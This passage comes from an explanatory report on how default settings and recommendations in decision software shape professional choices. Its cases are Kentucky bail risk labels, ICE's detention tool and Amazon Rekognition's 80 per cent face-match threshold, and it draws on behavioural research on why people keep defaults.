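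Albright also tested whether the recommendation itself, rather than the risk information, had changed decisions. Judges could hear the risk labels before June 2011, but the law made it compulsory to consider them. Albright therefore compared defendants who scored 13 points, which brought a recommendation of release, with those who scored 14, which did not. Once the gap that existed before the law was subtracted, the rate of release without money bail was 6.2 percentage points higher for those who scored 13, on a base of 16 per cent. Some judges had ignored the labels before the law. Albright estimated that judges had used them in about 80 per cent of cases, based on defendants near the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased releases without money bail by 30 to 40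 per cent for borderline defendants.

A separate check supports this. The share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among defendants with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk without a label. The main weaknesses are that the data include less than three months from before the law and that the 150-page bill also changed other things. To limit the second problem, Albright dropped the offences for which the bill told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

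Albright's explanation is about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge looks careless. If the judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody ever learns whether the person would have behaved. Write P(m) for the chance that a released defendant misbehaves and C(m) for what that costs the judge's reputation. P(d) is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and C(d) is what that costs the judge. In this model, the judge sets money bail when

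P(m) × C(m) > P(d) × C(d).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released defendant has a 0.2 chance of misconduct, which would be a loss of 10 to the judge, and that a defendant given money bail has a 0.5 chance of being detained, which would be a loss of 3. The expected loss is 2 for release and 1.5 for bail, so the judge sets bail. If the state then recommends release, the judge can say that the law called for it, and the loss from misconduct falls to 6. The expected loss from release is now 1.2, so the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated risk of misconduct has not changed.

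Albright did not observe blame directly, and the model is one explanation that fits the results. But Albright notes that judges in New York told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage conflicting pressures from the institutions around them.

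The line at 14 points was also a policy choice. Ninety per cent of cases fell below it, although judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that the state would have had to draw the line at 4 to match what judges were already doing. Either line could be used with the same predictions, just as a match threshold of 0.70 or 0.90 could be used with the same similarity scores.

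A 2019 study reported by The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. An earlier version of Albright's paper found that the recommendations had widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Some judges followed the recommendations more than others, which may explain part of this. Either way, the gap widened because judges could depart from a rule that was the same for everyone.

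The effect also faded, and by early 2016 more than half of the initial gain had disappeared, according to The Intercept. Nobody was checking how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

The Kentucky recommendation pushed judges towards leniency, against their habits. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) later changed a similar tool to push in the opposite direction. Since 2012, ICE officers have run the Risk Classification Assessment on people they arrest. It rates flight risk and danger to the public, and recommends what to do. A supervisor then approves the decision or changes it.

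In June 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Reuters revealed the change in 2018, and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed it. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the department as saying it made the change to match a presidential order calling for an end to "catch and release". The tool had already stopped recommending release on bond under the Obama administration, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*. ICE also changed the tool so that it referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. After that, it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

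Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change, which took effect on a single day, 5 June. Little else is likely to have shifted in that short period. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The June 2017 change mattered because officers had virtually never overridden the tool's detention recommendations, though they had overridden its release recommendations well over half the time. After the change, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, although these now covered many people for whom the tool would previously have recommended something else. If officers had been deciding independently, they would have had to override the tool far more often to keep releasing one person in ten. Supervisors also became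 more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Hausman's data did not include nationality or race, so the study cannot show which groups were most affected. On the same day, ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk, and Hausman could not separate its effect from that of the missing recommendation. Albright's Kentucky results make it more likely that the missing recommendation caused much of the change in outcomes.

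Political events may also have affected how officers used the tool. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, found that the rate at which officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool changed with the electoral cycle. Staff may start or stop following a default because of the news or their superiors, even if the software stays the same.

### Which defaults professionals override

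Professional staff overrule recommendations too often to be called passive. The direction of their overrides is more informative than the total. The rates below come from the Kentucky and ICE research and from two other American studies that Hausman summarises.

| Setting | Overrode the lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, median judge (American Constitution Society) | About two-thirds | No harsh recommendation existed |
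| ICE detention before June 2017 (Hausman) | Well over half | Virtually never |
| Criminal bail in another study (Hausman) | 12% | Over half |
| Diversion from the usual punishment, studied by Stevenson and Doleac (Hausman) | 57% | 27% |

In three of the four settings, staff mostly rejected lenient recommendations, and ICE officers accepted harsh ones almost automatically. The bail study in the third row shows the reverse, so officials do not always override towards punishment. They seem to override more readily when a recommendation runs against what their institution expects or rewards. That would explain why ICE officers almost never resisted detention advice, which suited their agency. Hausman suspects that the officers' lack of independence from their supervisors also helps to explain the pattern. Judges have more freedom, and they used it in different directions in different places.

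This explanation is inferred from a few settings, and the studies measured institutional pressure only indirectly. Professionals can also follow a wrong number without having a motive to do so. Albright describes research on American sentencing guidelines that used arithmetic mistakes in the recommended sentences and found that the errors carried over into the sentences judges imposed.

If the pattern holds for police, officers will tend to keep a face search default that produces more leads and work around one that produces fewer. Police lobbying against a stricter match threshold fits that prediction. In that case, a protective default in police software would resemble Kentucky's release recommendation. It may change a fair number of decisions, but many officers would depart from it, their departures may affect some groups more than others, and the effect may shrink after a few years. A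 default that produces more leads would resemble ICE's detention recommendation, which hardly anybody challenged.

Agencies often respond to overrides by looking at how frequent they are. A low rate can mean that the recommendations are good, that staff have stopped thinking about them, or that somebody has changed the recommendations to suit the staff. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules for ICE's risk assessment tool through years of records requests and a lawsuit. *Manipulating Risk* reports that ICE told supervisors from the beginning that they could override the tool where it conflicted with local detention policy, then rewrote the scoring to reduce the number of overrides. The agency reclassified some people from low to moderate danger and cut the number of risk categories for which the tool would recommend release or bond. Many of the remaining cases went straight to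 supervisors with no recommendation.

The override rate fell partly because the tool had come to match the agency's habits, which it was meant to correct. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received no documents that showed any.

Counts of overrides can also miss other human decisions. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial services and courts across eight American jurisdictions, and found that the officers who administer a risk assessment can override its result too. If an officer adjusts a score before a judge hears it, the judge's agreement is weak evidence that anyone followed the original recommendation. Similarly, a face-search analyst may rerun a poor photograph until the system returns a face. The log may then show that an officer accepted every default, without counting the searches that returned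 nothing.

An agency that wants to know whether its staff rely on a default needs to record what the system first recommended, who changed it and in which direction, and whom the decision affected. It also needs to keep each version of the setting. Without the older versions, Evans and Koulish could not have shown that ICE had moved the line between low and moderate danger, and a later reader would have seen only that officers increasingly agreed with the software.

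## Why people leave defaults alone

ICE officers accepted nearly every detention recommendation their software made, but the record of those decisions doesn't show why. They may have trusted whoever wrote the scoring rules, never seriously considered release, or wanted to avoid having to justify it. An agency that wants its staff to question a setting has to know which of these reasons applies. Making the settings menu easier to reach, for example, will change little if officers leave a setting alone because they believe an expert chose it.

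Psychologists and economists have tried to separate the effects of implied endorsement, cognitive bias and effort with experiments that remove one of them or make it unusually strong.

### Implied endorsement

A person deciding without knowing much will look for hints about what better informed people would do. A default is one such hint, because somebody chose it and presumably had a reason. The hint is useful only if people who set defaults tend to pick options they approve of. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and found that the choice of default could reveal the policymakers' attitudes and that people took the default as a recommendation.

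*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports that three of these studies produced the same results when repeated with 602 Americans. The researchers added a group that saw no default. People in this group still drew conclusions about what the policymaker wanted, so a designer cannot avoid sending a signal by removing the default. Participants also thought that not enrolling people by default was closer to having no default than enrolling them was. People may therefore see a feature that is switched off by default as neutral, even though someone chose that setting.

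People can even find advice in a setting that nobody thought about, as Spool's users did when Word's automatic saving was off.

When a default works as implied advice, its effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had weaker effects on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) lists a study in which sceptical shoppers moved away from the preset versions of products such as computers and holiday packages.

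*Default as advice?* reports an online experiment that measured how much of a default's effect comes from the advice it implies. The 1,076 Dutch participants made hypothetical decisions about their pension fund's policies on sustainable investment and interest rate risk. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 45 to 50 per cent. When the researchers removed the implied advice, preselection still raised the share by 11 to 22 points.

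The default had a weaker effect without advice every time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If participants were split evenly into three groups, a gap between two groups had to be about 7 points to be significant, and the ends of the two ranges are 6 to 8 points apart. The experiment was therefore too small to settle how much the advice contributed. It does suggest that a good part of the default effect remains without advice, at least for hypothetical choices. The effects also seemed stronger among people who knew less about finance. They have more need of advice but would also find it harder to work out an alternative, so this pattern fits effort as well as endorsement.

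A field experiment in Afghanistan removed the advice more thoroughly and used real money. For *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) worked with Roshan, the country's largest mobile phone operator, which gave 949 of its employees a savings account linked to their pay. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at either zero or 5 per cent of salary, which the employee could ask to change, and set the company's matching payment at 0, 25 or 50 per cent.

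Because the lottery was open, employees had no reason to think that the company had picked a rate to suit them. In a later survey, three-quarters of 816 employees agreed that the company had assigned the matching payments at random. Employees did not treat 5 per cent as the best rate either. Only six of 472 actively chose it, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10 per cent. Yet after two months, employees with the 5 per cent default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those whose default was zero. A default can evidently have a large effect even when people hardly see it as a recommendation. This result does not show that endorsement is weak where people trust whoever set the default.

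Police have fairly good reasons to defer to a vendor. Scores differ between products, so an administrator cannot know what a threshold of 0.6 will do without testing it or asking the vendor. Administrators can sensibly treat the default as the vendor's advice, but this fails if the vendor chose it for other customers or, like Amazon, recommends a different threshold to police. An operator may read the same default as an instruction from the police force and see changing it as disobedience.

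### Cognitive bias

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, a pattern psychologists call the endowment effect. They may treat a default as something they already own, and so see any alternative as a trade in which the losses feel larger than the gains.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, studied the mental steps that lead people to keep defaults. Their account, query theory, holds that people decide by asking themselves questions in sequence, such as what is good about keeping an option and what is good about changing it. The first question brings more reasons to mind, because recalling one set of reasons interferes with recalling the next. A default would then influence a choice by determining which question comes first.

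In one set of experiments, participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. Some participants were told the bulbs were incandescent, costing $9 in all, and others that they were efficient fluorescent ones, costing $54. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44 per cent chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20 per cent when the fluorescent bulbs were.

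Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts and marked each as for or against one type of bulb. Dinner and colleagues scored the order of the thoughts with the formula

Order = 2 × (M_other − M_default) ÷ n.

The score is 2 × (M_other − M_default) ÷ n, where n is the number of thoughts, M_default is the median position in the list of thoughts that favour the default, and M_other is the median position of those that favour the alternative. Someone who lists two thoughts for the default and then two for the alternative has medians of 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1, the highest possible. Listing them in the opposite order gives −1.

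Participants had more thoughts in favour of the installed bulbs, and those thoughts tended to come earlier. The order of their thoughts was also related to their choices. Among participants whose early thoughts tended to favour fluorescent bulbs, 9 per cent chose incandescent ones, compared with 60 per cent of the rest.

People might have decided first and then listed their reasons, so in a third experiment Dinner and colleagues dictated the order of the reasons. When participants had to list reasons for the installed bulb first, the default moved choices by 39 percentage points. When they had to list reasons for the other bulb first, the effect fell to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

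This is the best evidence that a starting point can produce a default effect by steering people's thoughts, but the experiment was small. Its 126 participants were split into four groups of about 31, so a difference between two groups had to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. A moderate default effect could have remained when the order was reversed without being detected.

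Another objection is that the original experiments were about the status quo, meaning an arrangement already in place, whereas a default is an option within a set of choices. Researchers who plan to repeat the experiments make this argument. *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making* (Chambers, 2023), a review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, describes their plan and recommended it before any data were collected. Police settings can be either. A threshold is only a default on the day it is installed, but after five years of searches it is also how the force works, and people may find it harder to give up.

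Dinner and colleagues also asked participants whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, or because most people would choose it. Neither answer predicted whether they kept the default. This is weak evidence against the endorsement explanation, since people often cannot say why they chose something, and a contractor willing to fit either bulb is giving little advice. Dinner and colleagues doubted that any one cause could explain default effects in every setting.

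Failing to notice a choice is a separate bias, and its importance seems to depend on the setting. At Roshan, employees received a text message every payday showing how much had gone into savings, and 96 per cent knew the rate of their matching payment. Extra reminders did not lead many to switch. An officer who runs face searches is more like the Google users who forgot to switch back from Bing, because nothing in the daily work reminds the officer of the match threshold unless the screen displays it.

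A candidate list also gives the officer a starting point. An officer who sees a stored face beside the probe image will naturally ask what the two have in common. If query theory holds for faces, the officer will think of similarities first and in greater number, and will recall fewer differences. This may be why the analyst put Williams forward despite the obstructed features, although we cannot tell from her notes.

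### Effort

Changing a default may take physical work, such as finding a form or a menu. It also takes thought, because the person has to decide what to change it to. Either can stop someone who is short of time.

Governments have sometimes increased the physical effort needed to opt out of a default. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement, according to Jachimowicz and colleagues. Few experiments vary the effort in this way, so there is less evidence on physical effort than its popularity as an explanation suggests.

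The Afghan experiment shows that a default can have a strong effect even when changing it takes little physical effort. Roshan's employees could change their savings rate by phone, email or text message, or through human resources, but 490 of the 949 never did so during the six-month trial. Among employees with no matching payment, 1 per cent of those whose default was zero were saving after two months, compared with 48 per cent of those whose default was 5 per cent. The default also kept some employees from taking a matching payment. Of those with a zero default who could have had a 50 per cent match, 39 per cent were still saving nothing. Across the whole trial, the 5 per cent default raised participation by about as much as a 50 per cent match did.

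Blumenstock and colleagues then tried to get employees to switch from their defaults. Text messages and surveys about money had little effect. Only a financial consultation worked, and the part most closely linked to switching was a calculation of how much the employee would save at different rates. Present-biased employees, who gave heavy weight to immediate costs over later benefits, were also more likely to keep the default the lottery had assigned them. Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that people kept postponing the mental effort of working out the right rate.

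The Afghan study's conclusion fits its results, but other explanations remain possible. The experiment was designed to separate five causes, including mental effort, inattention and procrastination, but not to test whether people treat the default as already theirs. The consultation may have worked partly by making employees think through the alternatives, much as Dinner and colleagues did with light bulbs. The participants were also all salaried staff at one company, and were better paid than most Afghans.

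Living with the default also changed some people's preferences. After six months the company stopped the matching payments and asked every employee to choose whether to keep saving. 45 per cent said yes, and the share was 10 percentage points higher among those who had started with the 5 per cent default. Some people who seem to keep a default out of inertia may have come to prefer it through experience, as some of the Google users who tried Bing did.

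Time pressure can make a default much stronger. White and colleagues asked people whether they would give ten cents they had just earned to charity, with either "yes" or "no" preselected. In their largest experiment, 637 Americans had either two seconds to decide or as long as they liked. With unlimited time, 66 per cent donated when donating was the default and 64 per cent when it was not. With two seconds, the gap was 46 percentage points among people who knew about the limit and 65 among those who did not. Across all their studies, which had 2,359 participants, the pooled gap was 45 points under time pressure and 10 points without it.

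These experiments are better evidence about people who cannot change a default than about people who don't bother to. Without a time limit, participants in two of the earlier experiments took about six seconds on average, so two seconds may have been too short for some to select the other option even if they wanted it. Time seems to matter less when people decide more slowly. In Dinner and colleagues' second experiment, participants who took about 23 seconds kept the default 57 per cent of the time, and those who took about 64 seconds kept it 62 per cent of the time. White and colleagues cite a study in which distracting people with a mental task did not make them more likely to keep the default.

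In many police systems, only an administrator can open the menu that changes the match threshold, so the default effect acts on the administrator rather than the officer. The administrator probably has the same difficulty as Roshan's employees. Changing a threshold takes a minute, but choosing a better one means working out how many right and wrong faces each value would return. A vendor could work this out by rerunning old searches at several thresholds and showing the administrator the results, as the consultation did for savings.

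Time pressure affects operators more. A patrol officer whose camera flags a passing car's number plate may have only seconds to react, so the officer is likely to accept whatever appears on the screen. An analyst reviewing a photograph from a theft five months earlier isn't under that pressure, and probably keeps a default more out of trust or habit.

### How the 2019 meta-analysis tested the causes

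Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for all three causes across the 58 sets of results they had pooled. Most of the original researchers had not measured why people kept the default, so two trained coders, a graduate student and a research assistant, judged from each study's design how far each cause was likely to have played a role. They rated endorsement and ease from 0 to 2, where a high score for ease meant that the default was hard to change. They marked endowment, the sense that the default is the status quo, as present or absent.

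| Cause | Change in default effect per point on the scale | Probability of a result this large by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (0 to 2) | +0.32 standard deviations | 0.038 |
| Endowment (0 or 1) | +0.31 standard deviations | 0.044 |
| Ease (0 to 2) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.75 |

On these figures, a design with the top rating for endorsement would have an effect 0.64 standard deviations larger than one with the bottom rating, a difference nearly as large as the average default effect in the whole meta-analysis. But the results for endorsement and endowment were only just statistically significant, and endowment was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for articles that had supplied several results.

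Effort may still affect whether people leave a default, even though the pooled studies found no clear effect of ease. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.34 to +0.24 per point, so the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The studies also varied little in difficulty, since researchers seldom deliberately make a default harder to leave. Comparing forms that all take one click to change cannot show the effect of requiring a notarised statement. Jachimowicz and colleagues give this limited variation as a possible reason for the missing effect and urge caution about it.

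The coders were also guessing what other people thought and felt. Their agreement on endorsement and ease was only moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rough ratings tend to hide real differences. Nobody assigned the causes at random, so a study with a trusted source behind its default may have differed from the others in many ways. The test therefore gives some reason to expect stronger default effects where people trust the source or feel that the preset option is already theirs, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed to a particular default effect.

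The same researchers call this "partial support" for the theory in *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They also suggest that defaults have more power over people who care little about the choice, as with search engines. By that reasoning, we would expect officers to leave a match threshold alone, since few care about the number, but to be more likely to change a setting that blocks a search they badly want to run.

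### A displayed match and the officer's judgement

Automation bias can look like a default effect, but it affects people who are making a choice rather than leaving one alone.

Default effects and automation bias can occur on the same screen. In facial recognition software, the number of faces on a candidate list may be a default. An officer who must click "match" or "no match" beside each face is making an active choice, but may click "match" because the software ranked that face first. If "match" is already ticked when the form opens, a default effect adds to the automation bias.

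In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to judge how alike pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a computer's decision on whether the two faces belonged to the same person, others saw a decision attributed to a human, and the rest saw no earlier decision. Volunteers who saw a decision shifted their own judgements towards it. It made no difference whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person, although they trusted people less than computers to identify faces.

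That last result fits better with the idea that any verdict serves as a starting point for the comparison that follows than with the idea that officers defer to machines. If the volunteers had been following advice, the source they trusted more should have swayed them more. Telling officers that the software makes mistakes might therefore do less than its designers hope, because the officers would still see the software's answer before forming their own.

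Reviewers would still make errors if they could not see the algorithm's decision. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study did not know the decision, but they accepted some of the algorithm's false matches because the faces looked alike. Automation bias would add to those mistakes.

An agency can separate the effect of the machine's verdict from the effect of a pre-ticked answer by showing officers the same pairs of faces on four versions of the screen: one with both, one with only the verdict, one with only the ticked answer, and one with neither. The agency has to know the right answer for every pair, and some pairs should show lookalikes whom the machine has wrongly matched, because agreeing with the machine when it is right is not a sign of bias.

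Dinner and colleagues' third experiment also suggests an easy change. Officers could write down the differences between two faces before they list the similarities, and before the screen shows a score or a rank. The experiment was about choosing light bulbs, which is very different from comparing faces, so an agency should include this version in the trial before making it a rule.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

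Dinner and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause. If people keep the default because switching takes effort, they suggest making it easier to switch. If people keep it because they take it as a recommendation, policymakers should either recommend it openly or explain that it is not a recommendation. If the default shapes people's preferences, the main task is to choose a good default.

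The table applies this advice to police software and adds automation bias, which agencies may mistake for a default effect. Experiments directly support only some of the remedies. The Afghan trial supports using worked comparisons rather than reminders, and the light bulb experiments support changing the order of questions. The other remedies are inferred from how each cause is supposed to work, so an agency should try them on a small scale first.

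| Cause | Sign that it is at work | Remedy that should help | Remedy that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied endorsement | Staff say the vendor or the force must have had a reason | Say who chose the value, for what use and on what evidence, and preset the value that the vendor really recommends | Easier menus, because staff who take the default as advice do not want to change it |
| Cognitive bias: the default as starting point | Staff give reasons for keeping the setting before any for changing it | Ask for the case against the preset option first | A notice that the default is not a recommendation |
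| Cognitive bias: not noticing | Staff cannot say what the setting is | Show the current value on the screen where they work | A better menu that nobody has a reason to open |
| Effort of making the change | Staff know which value they want but have not set it | Fewer steps, or one named person who makes the change on request | More training on why the setting matters |
| Effort of deciding | Staff know about the setting and could change it, but keep putting it off | Show what each value would have returned in past searches | Reminders and easier menus |
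| Lack of time | Staff keep the default when hurried and change it when they are not | Make the decision in advance, away from the incident | Guidance to read during the incident |
| Automation bias (a separate problem) | Staff accept more false matches when they can see the machine's verdict | Have staff record their own judgement before the verdict appears | Replacing a ticked answer with an active choice while the verdict stays on the screen |

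## Amazon Rekognition's 80 per cent threshold

Amazon Rekognition is an image analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells to the public. Customers build their own gallery and write software that sends Rekognition a probe image to compare with it. Rekognition scores each comparison from 0 to 100, and the customer's software can set a match threshold for each search. If it doesn't, Rekognition uses 80 per cent, which in 2018 was not Amazon's advice to police forces.

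### The ACLU's test

In July 2018 the ACLU of Northern California tested Rekognition on the US Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The group built a gallery from 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using their public photographs and Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5.2 per cent.

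Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. By these figures, Rekognition was about two and a half times as likely to falsely match a member of colour as a white member. The ratio is imprecise because there were only 28 cases, but a gap this wide would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if race made no difference.

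The test does not establish what caused the gap. Rekognition may have given higher scores to pairs of darker faces, as King's group found in its own research. The arrest photographs may also have included many people of colour, which would have given members of colour more possible lookalikes. Snow does not give the racial mix of the photographs. Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, another of the 28, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to demand a meeting, according to an ACLU press release.

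### Amazon's reply

Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, replied the next day in a blog post, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Wood argued that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. He said that a threshold of 80 per cent suited many general uses, but that police should use at least 99 per cent and treat a match as one piece of evidence among others. He added that police used Rekognition almost entirely to narrow down the candidates for a human to review. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* reports that Amazon also reran the test at 99 per cent on a gallery 30 times as large and got no false matches.

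Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests of face recognition, largely agreed with Amazon. He told Route Fifty that nobody would claim the ACLU's threshold was appropriate, and that whoever uses the technology is responsible for setting the threshold.

The rerun is good evidence that a higher threshold removes most false matches. But the people searched for were not in the gallery, so the rerun could not measure how many correct matches the higher threshold would miss, and a threshold of 100 would have done just as well.

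Amazon also conceded in its reply that its default was unsuitable for police. The ACLU had used that default, as any customer would when building a search without choosing a threshold.

### A recommendation that kept moving

Amazon's advice to police was less settled than Wood's post suggested. POGO put together a timeline of the company's public statements.

| Occasion | Threshold | Context |
|---|---|---|
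| Before the ACLU's test | 85% | Example in an Amazon blog post, produced with a police customer, about identifying persons of interest |
| July 2018 | At least 95% | A spokesperson's answer to reporters about the ACLU's test |
| July 2018, the same day by POGO's account | At least 99% | Wood's post |
| January 2019 | 99% | Reply to an MIT study of Rekognition |
| Days later | Lower values acceptable | Defence of a police customer that used no minimum |
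| Soon afterwards | 99% | Policy guidelines for identification and for any use that could threaten civil liberties |

Some of these statements are compatible. Amazon's documentation allowed police to go below 99 per cent when a longer list of possible matches would help, as in a search for a missing person. But in January 2019 Wood wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that police should use 99 per cent to identify persons of interest in an investigation. Within days, Amazon staff were defending a sheriff's office that did not.

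### Washington County

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged. It had uploaded about 300,000 mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* reports that when a reporter asked whether the office followed Amazon's guidance, a spokesperson answered, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

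The office had reasons for not setting the threshold at 99 per cent. It treated the results as leads rather than matches, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its own slides showed a correct match that scored 96.03 per cent, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. Grother's comments partly support this approach. He said police can set a threshold of practically zero when investigators have time to check every candidate, and gave the example of the man arrested for the 2018 shooting at a Maryland newspaper, who would not tell police his name. A high threshold becomes necessary when there are too many searches for the staff to check.

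Checking a match is harder without its score, though. Business Insider, citing the Washington Post, reports that deputies saw five possible faces for every search but no scores, so they could not tell which faces had scored high and which low.

The spokesperson's statement is also ambiguous. Rekognition applies an 80 per cent threshold when a program sets none, so some searches should return fewer than five faces or none. To get five every time, somebody must have entered a very low threshold, such as zero. If so, the county had replaced the default with a looser setting, in a system that Amazon had helped to design. Washington County is therefore an example of a customer departing from a recommendation, and it provides little evidence of how many police forces would have kept the default.

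### Why the recommendation had so little effect

Amazon's 99 per cent took effect only if a customer found the advice, accepted it and wrote it into the software.

Programmers could miss AWS's recommendation of a 99 per cent threshold for uses that need highly accurate matches, such as public safety. *SearchFacesByImage*, the AWS reference page for building a face search, describes the threshold as optional, gives the default as 80 per cent and uses 70 per cent as its example of another value. It mentions neither 99 per cent nor police. The recommendation appears elsewhere and leaves the choice to the customer. Washington County told Gizmodo that its investigators had received no direct training from Amazon, and an analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County wrote that Rekognition's documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

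Police forces also had little reason to follow Amazon's advice to use a 99 per cent threshold. A higher threshold gives them fewer leads and excludes some correct matches. Amazon told Gizmodo that a force using a threshold below 99 per cent was not using Rekognition irresponsibly, and declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used.

Amazon had a reasonable case for not making 99 per cent the default for everyone. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* suggests a threshold of about 80 for sorting holiday photographs, where the same person can look very different from one picture to the next, and about 95 for checking identities. One default had to serve both kinds of customer, as well as the police. But when Rekognition searches live video, it raises any threshold below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. That minimum is low, but it shows that Amazon could have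 enforced one for police too, instead of relying on advice alone.

### How gallery size multiplies false matches

The ACLU's 5.2 per cent result applies to a gallery of 25,000 faces. Many police galleries are much larger, which makes a false match more likely.

The ACLU's 535 searches made about 13.4 million comparisons between them (535 × 25,000). Dividing 28 by that number gives about 2.1 false matches per million comparisons. If every comparison has the same chance p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent of one another, then the chance that a search of N faces returns at least one false match is

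1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 2.1 in a million and N is 500,000, the probability is 0.65, or about two searches in three. The table applies the same rate to other galleries.

| Gallery | Searches that return a false match | Average number of false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (the ACLU's test) | 5% | 0.05 |
| 300,000 (Washington County) | 47% | 0.6 |
| 500,000 | 65% | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 88% | 2.1 |
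| 49 million (Michigan's gallery in the Williams case) | Practically all | About 100 |

These are rough estimates for people who are not in the gallery, and real rates differ partly because comparisons are not independent. Some people look like many others, and a mugshot gallery often holds several photographs of the same person, so false matches are concentrated in fewer searches. This doesn't change the average number of false matches, but it means that fewer than 65 per cent of searches produce one.

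Police photographs also differ from the ACLU's clear public portraits of members of Congress. Police often search with blurred stills, so they may miss the right person and still match a wrong one. *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing* (Gerchick and Cagle, 2024) cites NIST tests in which some algorithms had false match rates tens or hundreds of times higher for women over 65 born in West Africa than for young men born in Eastern Europe. An average rate can therefore greatly understate the risk of a false match for one group and overstate it for another.

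Rekognition has changed since 2018. AWS cites a test by iBeta, an independent laboratory, that used sharp, well-lit photographs and a threshold of 95. Of six groups defined by skin tone and sex, the one with the most false matches had 1.2 per million comparisons of different people. If that rate held for a whole gallery of 500,000, about 45 per cent of searches would still return at least one false match.

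Amazon's rerun used a gallery thirty times the size of the ACLU's, or about 750,000 faces. If Amazon searched for all 535 members of Congress and found no false matches, the true false-match rate could still be as high as one in 180 searches. At that upper limit, a search of Michigan's 49 million faces would return a false match about 30 per cent of the time, even with the threshold at 99. The real figure may be far lower, but 535 searches are too few to rule out 30 per cent. An agency needs to test the system on its own gallery and photographs before it chooses a threshold.

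### What a similarity score does not mean

Amazon has called the same score both "confidence" and "similarity", and "confidence" is easy to misread. Wood's January 2019 post described the score as a measure of how much the system trusts its result. AWS's more recent guide calls it a similarity score and leaves the customer to decide whether two faces match.

The chance that a returned face is the right one depends on the similarity score, how likely the person is to be in the gallery, and how many other people are in it. A score of 99 therefore does not mean a 99 per cent chance of a correct match. All 28 of the ACLU's false matches scored at least 80.

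Suppose police run 100 searches at a threshold of 80, half of the people they are looking for are in the gallery, and Rekognition finds 90 per cent of those. The police get 45 correct faces. At the ACLU's rate, they also get about five wrong ones from a gallery of 25,000, so 90 per cent of the faces returned are correct. With the same threshold and a gallery of 500,000, they get about 105 wrong ones, and only 30 per cent are correct.

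The score does not measure the probability of guilt either. Even a correct match only identifies the person in the photograph, and that person may have been a customer who left before the theft.

### The moratorium and the default since 2020

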